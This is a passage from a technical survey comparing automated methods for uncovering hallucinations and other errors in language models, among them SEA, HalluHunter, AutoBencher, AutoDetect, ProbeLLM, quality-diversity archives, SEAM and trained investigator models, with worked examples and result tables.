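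SEA's main protection against missing a gap in the target model's knowledge is its starting set, which has about three paragraphs from each of the 13 categories. After that, it never draws paragraphs from the whole knowledge base. If a gap covers 1% of Wikipedia, 40 random paragraphs have a 33% chance of including at least one from it. For a gap that covers 0.1%, the chance is 4%. SEA can still reach a gap it missed at the start, but only through a chain of similar paragraphs that the model also fails on. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the initial set.

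Choosing 40 paragraphs at random from the pool adds a little variety, because always taking the 40 closest matches would favor near-copies of earlier paragraphs. SEA also removes each source error from the knowledge base so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same paragraphs. But categories with many source errors add more paragraphs to the pool, so they tend to take up more of each new batch. Pruning probably makes this worse. If the model fails on one paragraph about bridge design but knows the rest of the subject well, SEA drops bridge design and uses its questions on subjects where the model fails more often. SEA finds more errors this way, but it misses isolated ones that would have made the set more varied.

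HalluHunter keeps drawing random triplets in every trial, but how many depends on how well the target model is doing. If its accuracy in one round is A, the shares of the next round are

- weak relations: 0.2
- similar entities: 0.8 × (1 − A)
- random triplets: 0.8 × A.

At 70% accuracy, typical of the seed round, 56% of the next questions are random and 24% are about similar entities. At 10%, which GPT-4o approached on open questions, only 8% are random and 72% are about similar entities. So the search uses the smallest share of random questions when it is finding the most errors. HalluHunter also never reuses a triplet. According to the paper, every round has 200 questions on each of five topics per domain, which would stop history questions from displacing philosophy questions, but the published algorithm has no step that enforces this.

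The rule about weak relations can widen or narrow the search. It moves between subjects that share only a kind of fact, so it could reveal that a model is bad at exact figures whether they concern atoms or rivers. This would be harder to discover with SEA, because two paragraphs about different subjects have different embeddings even if the model gets the numbers in both wrong. But the rule can also keep the search on one relation. In six rounds that *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* describes as comprising 6,000 questions, 831 of the questions put to Claude 3.5 Haiku were about prime factors. Some of these would have come up by chance, since Wikidata lists the prime factors of many numbers, but the paper doesn't report how many would come up under random sampling.

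One experiment in the paper lowered the threshold for a weak relation from 40% to 30%, which restricted the first rule to fewer relations. Narrowing the search gained practically nothing there, since average accuracy in Trial 5 was 37.1% instead of 37.3%, and the questions reached less of the database.

Both methods would behave differently on a stronger model. If a model gets 95% of questions right, 76% of HalluHunter's next round is random and only 4% follows up errors through similar entities, so it would start out much like random sampling. SEA might not start at all. If the model fails most of the questions on only 2% of paragraphs, there is a 45% chance that none of the first 40 paragraphs becomes a source error, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what to do in that case. A developer could lower the threshold to, say, five wrong answers out of 25, but all five could be answers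 to rewordings of a single question, which would be a much weaker reason to expect more errors nearby.

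## Having a language model propose new topics

After finding an error, SEA and HalluHunter look for something similar in a fixed collection of texts or facts. A language model can instead read a summary of the search so far and name a subject that the search has not tried, such as tax law after a run of questions about opera. Whether it does so or suggests another opera depends on its instructions and the results that the program shows it.

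### Topics chosen for their difficulty

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, has GPT-4 propose short descriptions of topics, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". For each topic, the program retrieves Wikipedia articles and GPT-4 writes 50 questions from them, which the target model answers without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then receives all the topics so far, with the target model's accuracy on each, and proposes five more. After eight rounds and some filtering, about 20 topics remain. In a comparison by Song and colleagues, AutoBencher's questions were easier than SEA's.

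In one example of such a list, the target model scores 90% on important events in World War II, 93% on key figures in the Industrial Revolution and 70% on the history of science. GPT-4 is instructed to propose topics on which the target model has low accuracy, so it would probably propose more history of science next.

The articles matter as much as the feedback. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without them, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus answered every question correctly. A model that relies on its own knowledge tends to write questions that other strong models can answer.

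AutoBencher's final output is a larger set of questions on a single topic. It chooses the topic using four measures:

- Salience is a yes-or-no test of importance. A factual topic passes if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
- Difficulty is 1 minus the highest accuracy that any model achieves on the topic.
- Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models.
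- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies that earlier benchmarks predict.

Among the salient topics, the program picks the one with the highest value of

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

To calculate novelty, the program fits a linear regression that predicts 17 models' scores on the new topic from their scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores. For example, suppose there are only four models, and the regression predicts the order A, B, C, D. If they finish in that order, the rank correlation is 1 and the novelty is 0. If A comes last and the others keep their order, the rank correlation is −0.2 and the novelty is 1.2.

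Novelty here depends on the pattern of scores across models, not the variety of errors. All four models could get half the questions wrong in ways no benchmark had revealed before, and novelty would still be 0 as long as they ranked in the expected order. A developer testing only one model couldn't calculate novelty, because a single model has no ranking. The program calculates novelty and separability only at the end, when it chooses among the topics GPT-4 has already proposed, so neither guides the search. Li and colleagues leave diversity and coverage as goals for future work.

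The salience filter removes topics that nobody is likely to ask about, but it can also remove useful ones. Models are often least accurate on obscure subjects, so a search limited to popular articles will miss many of their errors.

### How much of the difficulty came from the topic

Li and colleagues also ran AutoBencher without feedback, asking GPT-4 for important, difficult and diverse topics but not showing it any accuracies. In a separate check, they gave the topics from the full version to crowdworkers, who wrote their own questions using Wikipedia. The table gives the difficulty of each set.

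| Subject | Existing benchmarks | AutoBencher without feedback | Full AutoBencher | Crowdworkers, same topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 | 0.268 |

Feedback made the questions harder in all three subjects. But the crowdworkers' questions on the same topics were much easier than GPT-4's, so a good part of the difficulty came from how GPT-4 wrote the questions. Mistakes may also explain some of it, since annotators judged about 7% of AutoBencher's history and science answers to be wrong.

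The crowdworkers' questions also help test whether a reported weakness is real. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth or seventh among the 17 models. On Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, it ranked 15th on both AutoBencher's questions and the crowdworkers'. On the Permian extinction, it ranked 14th on AutoBencher's questions but fifth on the crowdworkers'. Gemini Pro therefore seems to have a real gap in its knowledge of Fordism, but its low rank on the Permian extinction may be due more to the particular questions GPT-4 wrote.

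Different runs can also choose different topics. When Li and colleagues allowed more randomness in GPT-4's proposals, AutoBencher chose trade disputes over rare-earth elements instead of Fordism, with similar scores on all three numerical measures. A developer who wants varied errors would therefore find the list of all the topics tried, with the accuracy on each, more useful than several hundred questions about the chosen topic.

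### AutoDetect and its list of topics

One way to stop a model from returning to the same subject is to have it write a list of subjects first. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three roles, all played by language models. The Examiner breaks a task into categories and then into specific points, such as angle calculations within geometry. The Questioner writes five questions for each point, then writes more based on those on which the target model scored worst. The Assessor reads the failures and suggests new points, which the Examiner adds to the list.

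Because each point has its own questions, one easy source of errors can't use up all the questions. Cheng and colleagues compared AutoDetect with OPRO, which repeatedly improves on its earlier attempts, and PAIR, a baseline from safety research. On instruction-following tasks, Llama-2-7B failed 72.9% of OPRO's questions, 62.3% of PAIR's and 56.8% of AutoDetect's. But AutoDetect's questions shared the least wording with each other, with an overlap score of 0.25, against 0.41 for OPRO and 0.45 for PAIR. According to Cheng and colleagues, OPRO and PAIR kept exploiting the same weaknesses (mode collapse).

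They then trained Llama-2-7B on each method's questions, with answers from GPT-4. Its score on a separate instruction-following test rose from 32.3% to 42.5% with AutoDetect's questions, but only to 34.8% with OPRO's and 37.2% with PAIR's. AutoDetect improved the model most, despite having the lowest failure rate of the three methods. The variety of its questions may not be the only reason.

On coding tasks, however, OPRO's questions were more varied than AutoDetect's, with an overlap of 0.38 against 0.46. Cheng and colleagues tested only instructions, mathematics and coding, not factual recall. AutoDetect would need a better verifier for facts, because GPT-4 writes its reference answers without looking anything up, and human annotators judged only 87.3% of them correct. The list of topics is also limited to what the Examiner and the Assessor propose.

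### ProbeLLM's two branches

ProbeLLM has no list of topics. Its capped formula rewards finding many failure modes with several examples of each, so ProbeLLM alternates between two ways of writing a question, called Macro and Micro.

The search starts by asking the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has found a set number of errors. These errors become the starting points of two trees, one for each branch. Each node contains a question, its reference answer, the target model's answer and the verifier's verdict. When the search extends a node, a language model writes a new question, which becomes the node's child.

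The Macro branch looks for new topics. From time to time, the program embeds the past questions and groups them into a chosen number of clusters. It then shows the question generator the question nearest the centre of each cluster and prompts it to write a question on a different topic. If the questions shown were about naval battles, opera and drug doses, the generator might look up building codes on the web and write a question about the minimum width of a staircase.

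Huang and colleagues describe the Micro branch as making controlled changes to one question, such as replacing one entity with another. If the target model gave the wrong year for one opera's premiere, the next question might be about another opera by the same composer. Several such errors would suggest a failure mode rather than an isolated mistake.

The toolkit's documentation gives a less informative example. In ProbeLLM's *Core Concepts*, the target model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, and the Micro branch rewords the question three times. The rewordings could show whether the error depends on phrasing, but even if the model fails all three, it has only one fact wrong.

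### Choosing the next question to extend

The search has to decide which node to extend, and it uses a standard rule called an upper confidence bound. The rule favors nodes that have led to many errors, but it also gives a bonus to nodes that the search has rarely visited, because their error rates are still uncertain. For a parent u and its child v, the score is

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

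where N counts visits, E(v) counts the errors found on visits through v, and β sets the size of the bonus. The search moves to the child with the highest score and repeats the comparison there, until it reaches a node with room for another child. After testing the new question, it adds one visit to every node along the path, and one error as well if the target model was wrong.

Suppose β is 1 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. One child, A, has produced six errors in eight visits, and another, B, has produced one in two. (The other ten visits went to other children with lower scores.) Their scores are

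A: 6/8 + √(ln 20 / 8) ≈ 0.75 + 0.61 = 1.36

B: 1/2 + √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72.

The search chooses B, even though A has the higher error rate, because it has visited B only twice, which is little evidence. If the target model answers the next question under B correctly, B's score falls to about 1.34 and A's rises slightly to 1.37, so the search goes back to A. If the target model gets it wrong, B's score is about 1.67 and the search stays with B.

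The value of β therefore matters a great deal. ProbeLLM's documentation page *MCTS Search Engine* gives a default of 1.414, which makes the bonus about 40% larger than in this example. The program also visits any unvisited child before it compares scores.

The same rule divides the budget between the two branches. If 30% of Macro questions and 60% of Micro questions produced errors, with β equal to 1, the Macro branch would get about 16 of the first 100 questions. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions in the main results, the Macro branch's share was often more than half. Under this rule, that suggests Macro questions produced errors about as often as Micro ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions, the Macro share ranged from 12% to 50%, so Micro questions probably produced errors more often in most of those runs.

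### The tree rewards any error

Huang and colleagues' formula stops counting errors in a failure mode once they reach a cap, such as ten, but the tree gives full credit for any wrong answer, even one that repeats the previous error in different words.

An appendix on the theory of ProbeLLM makes the consequence clear. It defines the regret after T questions as

R_T = Tμ* − (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_T),

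where μ* is the error rate in the area where the target model is weakest and μ_t is the expected error rate in the area chosen for question t. Huang and colleagues argue that the average regret, R_T / T, falls to zero as the search continues. In the example of the minor battle dates, with error rates of 80% for the dates and 10% for everything else, a search that divides its questions evenly has an average regret of 0.35. The only way to bring that to zero is to ask about battle dates almost all the time. So the proof, if its assumptions hold, guarantees mode collapse in the long run. ProbeLLM's runs are too short to get that far, with 100 questions for each benchmark.

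The bonus for rarely visited nodes delays this, but it depends only on visit counts, not on what the questions are about. Two child nodes might contain questions about the dates of neighbouring battles, and the one with fewer visits would still get the larger bonus. The bonus does make the search return to several of its starting questions, which adds variety if those questions differ enough from each other.

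New subjects therefore depend mainly on the Macro prompt, and the published method doesn't check whether the generator has followed it. Automated Capability Discovery does check for overlap and discarded most of its proposals, which suggests that asking a model for something new often isn't enough.

The documented code departs from the paper in ways that could make repetition more likely. It shows the generator five past failures that are far apart, instead of the centers of clusters. To find them, it picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the failure farthest from all those already chosen. This gives a wide spread, but it may favor odd questions over typical ones. The code also doesn't show the generator subjects where the target model answered everything correctly, so the generator could propose them again. Once a search has found errors in 30 subjects, five examples leave out at least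 25 of them.

In the same code, the Macro prompt contains the five failures but not the question at the node the search has chosen to extend. The new question may therefore be unrelated to its parent. If it is unrelated, a node's error rate is a poor predictor of what the search will find at its next child, and much of the comparison of scores in the Macro tree has no purpose.

A simple change would be to count an error only if its failure mode is still below the cap. The program would then have to group errors during the search instead of afterwards, and a new error could change the earlier groups. But the search would optimize for something close to its stated goal.

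### Error rates for twelve models

Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and eight models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral, GPT-oss-20b, Granite 4.0, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-14B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4. The starting questions came from five benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). The table shows the share of ProbeLLM's questions that each of seven of these models got wrong.

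| Target model | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| Ministral-14B | 70% | 65% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 70% | 59% | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 73% | 69% | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Granite 4.0 | 72% | 75% | 83% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |

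These are not hallucination rates, because only MMLU and TruthfulQA are mainly about facts, and even a search that starts from a factual question can move on to a calculation. Across the experiments, the question generator used Python more than any other tool. The two failure modes that Huang and colleagues describe in detail involve database design and arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, not gaps in factual knowledge. A developer looking for hallucinations would have to restrict the generator to factual questions.

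On four of the five benchmarks, the error rate rose as the search went deeper into the tree. That is some evidence that following past errors works, although later questions may also have been more complicated.

Error rates depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of questions wrong on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama-3.3-70B did. The other three target models in this test also did worse on Llama's questions. Llama is the weaker generator, so the higher rates could come from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers instead of better searching. Huang and colleagues audited question quality but didn't report separate results for each generator.

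Results from newer models are also unclear. In *LivingArena* (2026), language models question one another to expose failures. When ten questioners returned to a domain where they had already exposed a failure, they found 37 more failures with 125 questions (30%). GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14 of 25 questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 4 of 20, but the samples are so small that the 95% confidence intervals overlap (37% to 73% and 8% to 42%).

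### Comparison with AutoDetect and PAIR

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect and PAIR, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions and Llama-3.1-8B as the target model.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

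ProbeLLM had the highest error rate every time, and human raters also judged its questions clearer and its reference answers more often correct. But this comparison used a new, shorter version of AutoDetect. It starts with five questions from each benchmark, asks a model to name topics based on the failures, and writes three harder questions for each topic, for at most three rounds. It omits the Examiner's initial list, which was AutoDetect's main protection against repetition. Huang and colleagues say the baselines have different goals and serve only as reference points.

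Error rates also can't show which method finds more varied errors. OPRO had a higher error rate than AutoDetect on following instructions, although it kept returning to the same weaknesses. Huang and colleagues also count clusters of errors, which is more relevant, but those counts depend on how the program groups the errors.

ProbeLLM's questions are expensive compared with SEA's. Writing a question, establishing the reference answer and judging the response costs between 5 and 10 cents on average, depending on the benchmark and the branch. For MMLU, a Macro question costs about 8 cents and a Micro question nearly 10, so looking for a new subject isn't necessarily more expensive than varying an old question. A SEA question costs about 0.2 cents, so asking about a fact in five different wordings costs roughly 1 cent. A developer could therefore check several times as many facts with SEA for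 the same money, but only facts in Wikipedia.

### Whether the Macro branch adds variety

The most direct test would be to run ProbeLLM with and without the Macro branch, on the same target model and with the same budget, and compare how many failure modes each version finds. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this experiment. In the closest analysis, Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the error rate and the balance of Macro and Micro questions.

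They conclude that the search needs both branches, Macro exploration to find diverse failures and Micro questions to supply further evidence. That may be true, but the analysis doesn't test it, because a search confined to one weakness can have the same error rate as one that covers 50. The missing experiment, a second run of 500 questions, would cost about $37 at these prices.

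## Keeping an archive with a place for each kind of question

A search that gets full credit for every wrong answer will keep generating questions about minor battle dates for as long as the model gets them wrong. Quality-diversity search removes much of the reward for this repetition. It divides the possible questions into cells, such as "when" questions about chemistry or "who" questions about sport, and keeps only the best question it finds for each cell, so a second error in the same cell adds nothing.

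The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described for problems such as robot design. An engineer might want the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, instead of a single fastest robot. In a search for hallucinations, questions replace robots, and features such as topic and wording replace height and weight. The best question for each combination is one that the target model gets wrong. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies the same method to practice problems for training language models.

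### One cycle through a small grid

Suppose a developer chooses three topics and three question forms, which makes nine cells. After a few questions, the archive might look like this:

| | Who | When | How many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | Who discovered niobium? (wrong) | empty | How many protons does iron have? (right) |
| Music | Who composed *Rusalka*? (right) | When did Mozart die? (right) | empty |
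| Sport | Who won the first Tour de France? (wrong) | empty | empty |

The program picks a question from the archive at random, here the one about niobium, and a destination cell, here "when" questions about chemistry. The question generator then changes the question to fit that cell, a step called mutation. The result is "When did Charles Hatchett discover niobium?" The correct answer is 1801, but the target model outputs 1844. The cell is empty, so the program stores the new question there.

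In the next cycle, the program starts from this question and tries to produce a "when" question about music. The generator writes "When did Adolphe Sax patent the saxophone?", and the target model answers 1861 instead of 1846. The new question replaces the one about Mozart, which the target model answered correctly. If the target model had also answered the new question correctly, the program would have kept the Mozart question and discarded the new one.

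Mouret and Clune's original version of MAP-Elites makes a random change, then works out which cell the result belongs in. They point out that nobody would need MAP-Elites if a program could go directly to any chosen cell. A language model can come close to this, because a developer can ask it for a "when" question about music. It is therefore worth testing whether mutating old questions works better than writing new ones from scratch.

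### Trivia questions in 400 cells

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) ran that test on trivia questions in *Rainbow Teaming*, targeting Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from 2023. Their archive had 400 cells, one for each combination of ten topics (such as "Food and Cooking"), four question words (who, what, where and when) and ten length ranges between 24 and 96 characters.

Their program chooses target cells at random but favors those that don't yet hold a good question. A language model then changes the old question's topic, question word and length, one at a time. The program discards the new question if it shares too much wording with the old one.

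A larger model from the same family, Llama 2-chat 70B, answers the same question, because there are no reference answers to compare against. A judging model then decides whether the question is factual and objective, and whether the larger model's answer is better. If both are true, the question enters the archive with a score of 1. Otherwise it gets a score of 0.1 and can enter only an empty cell. It may still be a useful starting point for later mutations there.

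| Method | Cells filled | Average score | Overlap in wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutating archived questions | 97% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Writing each question from scratch | 90% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Mutation did better than writing from scratch on all three measures. It found errors for about 350 of the 400 cells, compared with about 275 for writing from scratch, if the average score covers only the filled cells. Writing from scratch left gaps mainly among the shortest questions.

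Some of those errors are clear. The target model named the ship in *Moby-Dick* as the USS Enterprise, while the larger model correctly answered the Pequod. Another question was where someone first proposed the "famous equation" for the strength of a celestial body's gravitational pull. The target model answered "Galileo", which isn't a place. The larger model's answer, "Cambridge", is doubtful too, since Newton did some of the work in Lincolnshire and published it in London. The grid makes questions like this more likely because it has a slot for "where" questions on every topic, even those in which places seldom matter.

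The larger model may also share some of the target's mistakes, since both come from the same family. A developer testing the best model available may have no better model to compare it with, so the verifier would have to look up sources instead.

### What a full grid can hide

Mouret and Clune say that the members of an archive are diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". In the small grid above, the two niobium questions fill two cells, but both errors could come from one gap in the model's knowledge. In the trivia experiment, the program could lengthen the *Moby-Dick* question to fill several length ranges. The check on wording might not prevent this, because it compares each new question only with the question it was made from.

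An error can also replace a different error in the same cell. All "who" questions about history and culture within one range of lengths share a cell, so an error about a Byzantine emperor could replace one about a Brazilian general. If each cell corresponded to exactly one failure mode, the number of cells with errors would equal the result of Huang and colleagues' formula with a cap of one. That cap is too low to distinguish a failure mode from an isolated mistake. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several questions in each cell, which would help with both problems.

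Each added feature multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Adding ten regions and ten historical periods would turn the 400 cells into 40,000, many of them pointless, such as the one for questions about smartphones in ancient Rome. Even then, the grid wouldn't separate errors by a feature nobody had thought to include, such as whether the answer is an exact figure. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed features as a limitation and propose finding features automatically in future work.

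### SEAM's ten types of error

In *SEAM*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) test models that answer questions about images. They wrote a library of ten "skills", each of which guides the question generator towards one type of error, such as miscounting objects, misreading text or making a false claim about something visible. It also has three ways of framing a question, such as including a false premise, and five answer formats. SEAM gives every type of error the same number of images, so an easy type can't crowd out the others, but it doesn't keep a best question for each combination of skill, framing and format.

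For each image, SEAM has one model write a question and a reference answer, and another model check them. If the question is invalid, or if the target model answers it correctly, the first model gets feedback and one more attempt. A model also reads the record of past questions for each skill and edits the rules for writing those questions. SEAM keeps an edit only if, on a separate set of images, the share of valid questions doesn't fall and the share of images that produce an error rises by at least 2.5 percentage points.

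In one example, a question about a beach chair that wasn't in the picture did not mislead the target model. Under the edited rules, the generator asked about a kiteboard that wasn't in a picture with a kite, and the model gave a false answer.

The table gives averages for GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 1,200 test images. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

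| Version | Valid questions | Images that produced an error | Errors per valid question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 74.7% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Second attempt with feedback | 97.9% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Feedback and edited rules | 98.8% | 27.7% | 28.0% |

About half of the improvement from feedback came from repairing invalid questions. A second attempt without feedback helped much less. In a smaller test on GPT-5.2, two attempts produced errors on 28.7% of images when the second used feedback and 17.3% when it did not.

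With one question per image, SEAM also found more errors than three fixed benchmarks in all 12 comparisons. The largest difference was for GPT-5.2 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there. The error rate rose from 11% to 38%. But SEAM had an advantage because it had already used 800 other images to adapt its rules to each target model.

Human checkers agreed with 97.4% of the hallucinations that the judging model reported for GPT-5.2, so most of these errors are probably real. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 93% of the images used to test for unsupported claims about intentions or the future, but on under 2% of those used to test properties such as color and shape. Unsupported claims and counting together made up 69% of its errors. Without quotas, the search would probably have spent nearly all of its questions on these two categories.

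Only one of the ten types, false claims about visible things, is close to a closed-book factual error. SEAM produced such errors on 4% to 25% of the relevant images, depending on the target model.

Zhang and colleagues don't measure how varied the errors are within each type. The edited rules could make the errors less varied, for example if most questions about missing objects start to follow the kite and kiteboard pattern. SEAM also can't add an eleventh type, because the edits change how it writes questions but not the list of skills.

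### Letting a model decide what is new

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) has an archive but no grid. The question generator receives some earlier tasks and proposes a new one, which it can revise up to five times based on the target model's results. GPT-4o then compares the new task with the five most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is "interestingly new", considering its subject, its difficulty, the ability it tests and whether the target model succeeded.

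When GPT-4o was both generator and target, the 1,330 tasks that passed fell into 25 clusters, including music, recipes, contracts and spatial puzzles. Based on the success rates Lu and colleagues give for each cluster, GPT-4o failed about 143 of these tasks, across 21 of the clusters. Puzzles and advanced mathematics accounted for nearly a third of the failures. GPT-4o failed only one of the 60 history tasks, but many of those asked for stories or alternative histories, so this is weak evidence about its factual knowledge.

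In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks valid and mostly agreed with the automated verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The automated judge slightly overrated the answers, so it probably missed some failures.

About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty check after 5,000 attempts. This could mean that many kinds of task remained, or that the check was too easy to pass. Lu and colleagues' run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator gives some reason to suspect that the check was too easy. It produced 2,873 accepted tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice as many tasks as GPT-4o had produced for the same target model. But nine of the clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, storytelling and linguistics, and these nine contain 22% of the tasks. Each task may have looked new compared with its five neighbors, even though the generator kept returning to one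 theme.

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses a similar check to build varied sets of recommendations, such as companies to buy, each with a reason. A model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbors. A novel recommendation enters the archive immediately. Any other replaces its nearest neighbor only if it wins a blind comparison between the two. This keeps the competition of MAP-Elites without fixed cells, but the size of the archive then depends on how readily the model classifies recommendations as novel.

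### What it costs to drop the grid

Models' judgments of novelty can be very unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of research ideas. Removing a warning against trivial ideas from the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a mix of human- and model-written ideas from 69.1 to 81.8 out of 100, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.4 to 70.3. When a judge compared two ideas, another small change to the prompt could reverse more than half of its verdicts. Supplying related papers or allowing more reasoning helped little.

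Judging research is harder than ACD's check because it requires knowing what other researchers have done, while ACD's judge is given the tasks to compare. But ACD's judge still has to decide when a variation is too trivial to count, and the part of the prompt about this made a big difference here.

A judge may also overrate another model's work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that models rated model-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to questions from real papers, while experts in the subject preferred those from the papers.

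The check also costs money. ACD's main run cost $450, or about 34 cents per accepted task and $3.15 per failure. Much of this was spent on the 3,670 proposals that ACD didn't keep, many of which the target model had already attempted. With a fixed grid, the program chooses the cell before writing the question, so it doesn't need a model to judge novelty.

A grid also shows which kinds of question are missing. In the trivia experiment, about 12 of the 400 cells were still empty at the end. A developer could check whether each one was empty because no sensible question fits it or because the search failed to find one. If the generator never writes a question about building codes, an archive without cells will not show the gap.

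## Training a model to write varied questions

The question generators described so far are ready-made language models that follow instructions. A developer can also train the generator, changing its parameters so that it gets better at finding errors in one target model. Training can make mode collapse worse, because each success makes similar questions more likely. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that generators rewarded only for success lost more than a third of their variety while their success rate kept rising.

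Li and colleagues, whose example of the vampire and the blue veins appeared earlier, designed a training method to counter this. They call their generators investigator models.

### From an answer back to a prompt

An investigator model receives an answer and writes a prompt that is likely to make the target model produce it. Finding such a prompt is hard because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Li and colleagues therefore train one investigator on many answers, instead of running a separate search for each.

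Let y be the wanted answer and x a prompt. The target model gives y in response to x with probability p_m(y | x), and the investigator writes x, when given y, with probability p_θ(x | y). Training aims to maximise

L = R + β₁H − β₂C,

where each term is an average over the wanted answers and the prompts that the investigator writes for them:

- R, the reward, is the average of log p_m(y | x). It rises as the prompts make the wanted answers more likely.
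- H, the entropy, is the average of −log p_θ(x | y). It is zero if the investigator always writes the same prompt for a given answer, and it grows as the investigator spreads its choices.
- C is the average of −log p_m(x). It is large for gibberish, so subtracting it favors fluent prompts.

The investigator that maximises L writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

p_m(y | x)^(1/β₁) × p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁).

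If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the investigator writes each prompt x with the probability that x was the prompt, given that y was the answer. Suppose there are only two possible prompts, equally fluent, which produce the wanted answer 80% and 40% of the time. Without the entropy term, the best investigator would always write the first. With both weights at 1, it would write the first two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1 in their main experiment on web text, which would make the split 76% to 24%.

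### Three stages of training

Getting a model's answer to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given answer. The first stage therefore takes prompts from an existing collection, records the target model's answers, and trains the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. Li and colleagues made a million of these answer-prompt pairs for the web-text experiment. After this stage, the investigator's prompts are usually on the right subject but often don't produce the wanted answer.

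The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model from comparisons. The investigator writes five prompts for the same answer, and the program compares them in pairs. In each pair, the winner is the prompt that makes the target model more likely to give that answer. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the winner relative to the loser. The comparison requires the target model's probability for an answer the developer has chosen. Developers can calculate this for their own models, but many commercial services don't reveal it.

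Li and colleagues saw some DPO runs collapse into prompts that mostly asked the target model to repeat the desired text. This happened even though DPO in theory already rewards entropy, because it approximately maximises L with β₁ equal to β₂.

The third stage adapts the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956 that builds a solution by averaging in one simpler solution at a time. The DPO model counts as round 1. Each later round goes back to the investigator from the first stage and trains it again with DPO, but with a new reward:

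log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_(i−1)(x | y).

Here p_(i−1) is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds, and λ = β₁ − β₂. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it gives a large bonus to prompts that the earlier investigators would almost never write. This bonus comes from the entropy term. Adding a little probability to a prompt changes the entropy at a rate of −log p(x | y) − 1, which is highest for the rarest prompts.

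After round i, the program updates the average:

p_i = (1 − 1/i) p_(i−1) + (1/i) q_i,

where q_i is the new investigator. After four rounds, each investigator has a weight of one quarter, so the combined model amounts to picking one of the four at random and using its prompt.

The size of λ determines how strongly each round avoids the prompts of earlier rounds. Suppose a request for repetition works 80% of the time, and the earlier investigators write it half the time. A new kind of prompt works 40% of the time, and they write it once in a thousand. With λ = 0.5, as in the web-text experiment, the old prompt scores 0.12 and the new one 2.54. With λ = 0.1, which Li and colleagues used for hallucinations, the old prompt scores higher, at −0.15 against −0.23. Real prompts are long and each is far less probable than these, so the bonuses are larger, but the smaller λ still allows more repetition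 of earlier kinds of prompt.

### Collapse and repair on web text

Li and colleagues tested the three stages on 4,096 passages of ordinary web text. For each passage, the investigator had to write a prompt that would lead Llama-3.1 8B to continue with exactly that passage. They used the version of Llama that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The scores in the table are logarithms of the passage's probability, so closer to zero is better. The "best score" is the score of the most successful of several prompts for each passage.

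| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
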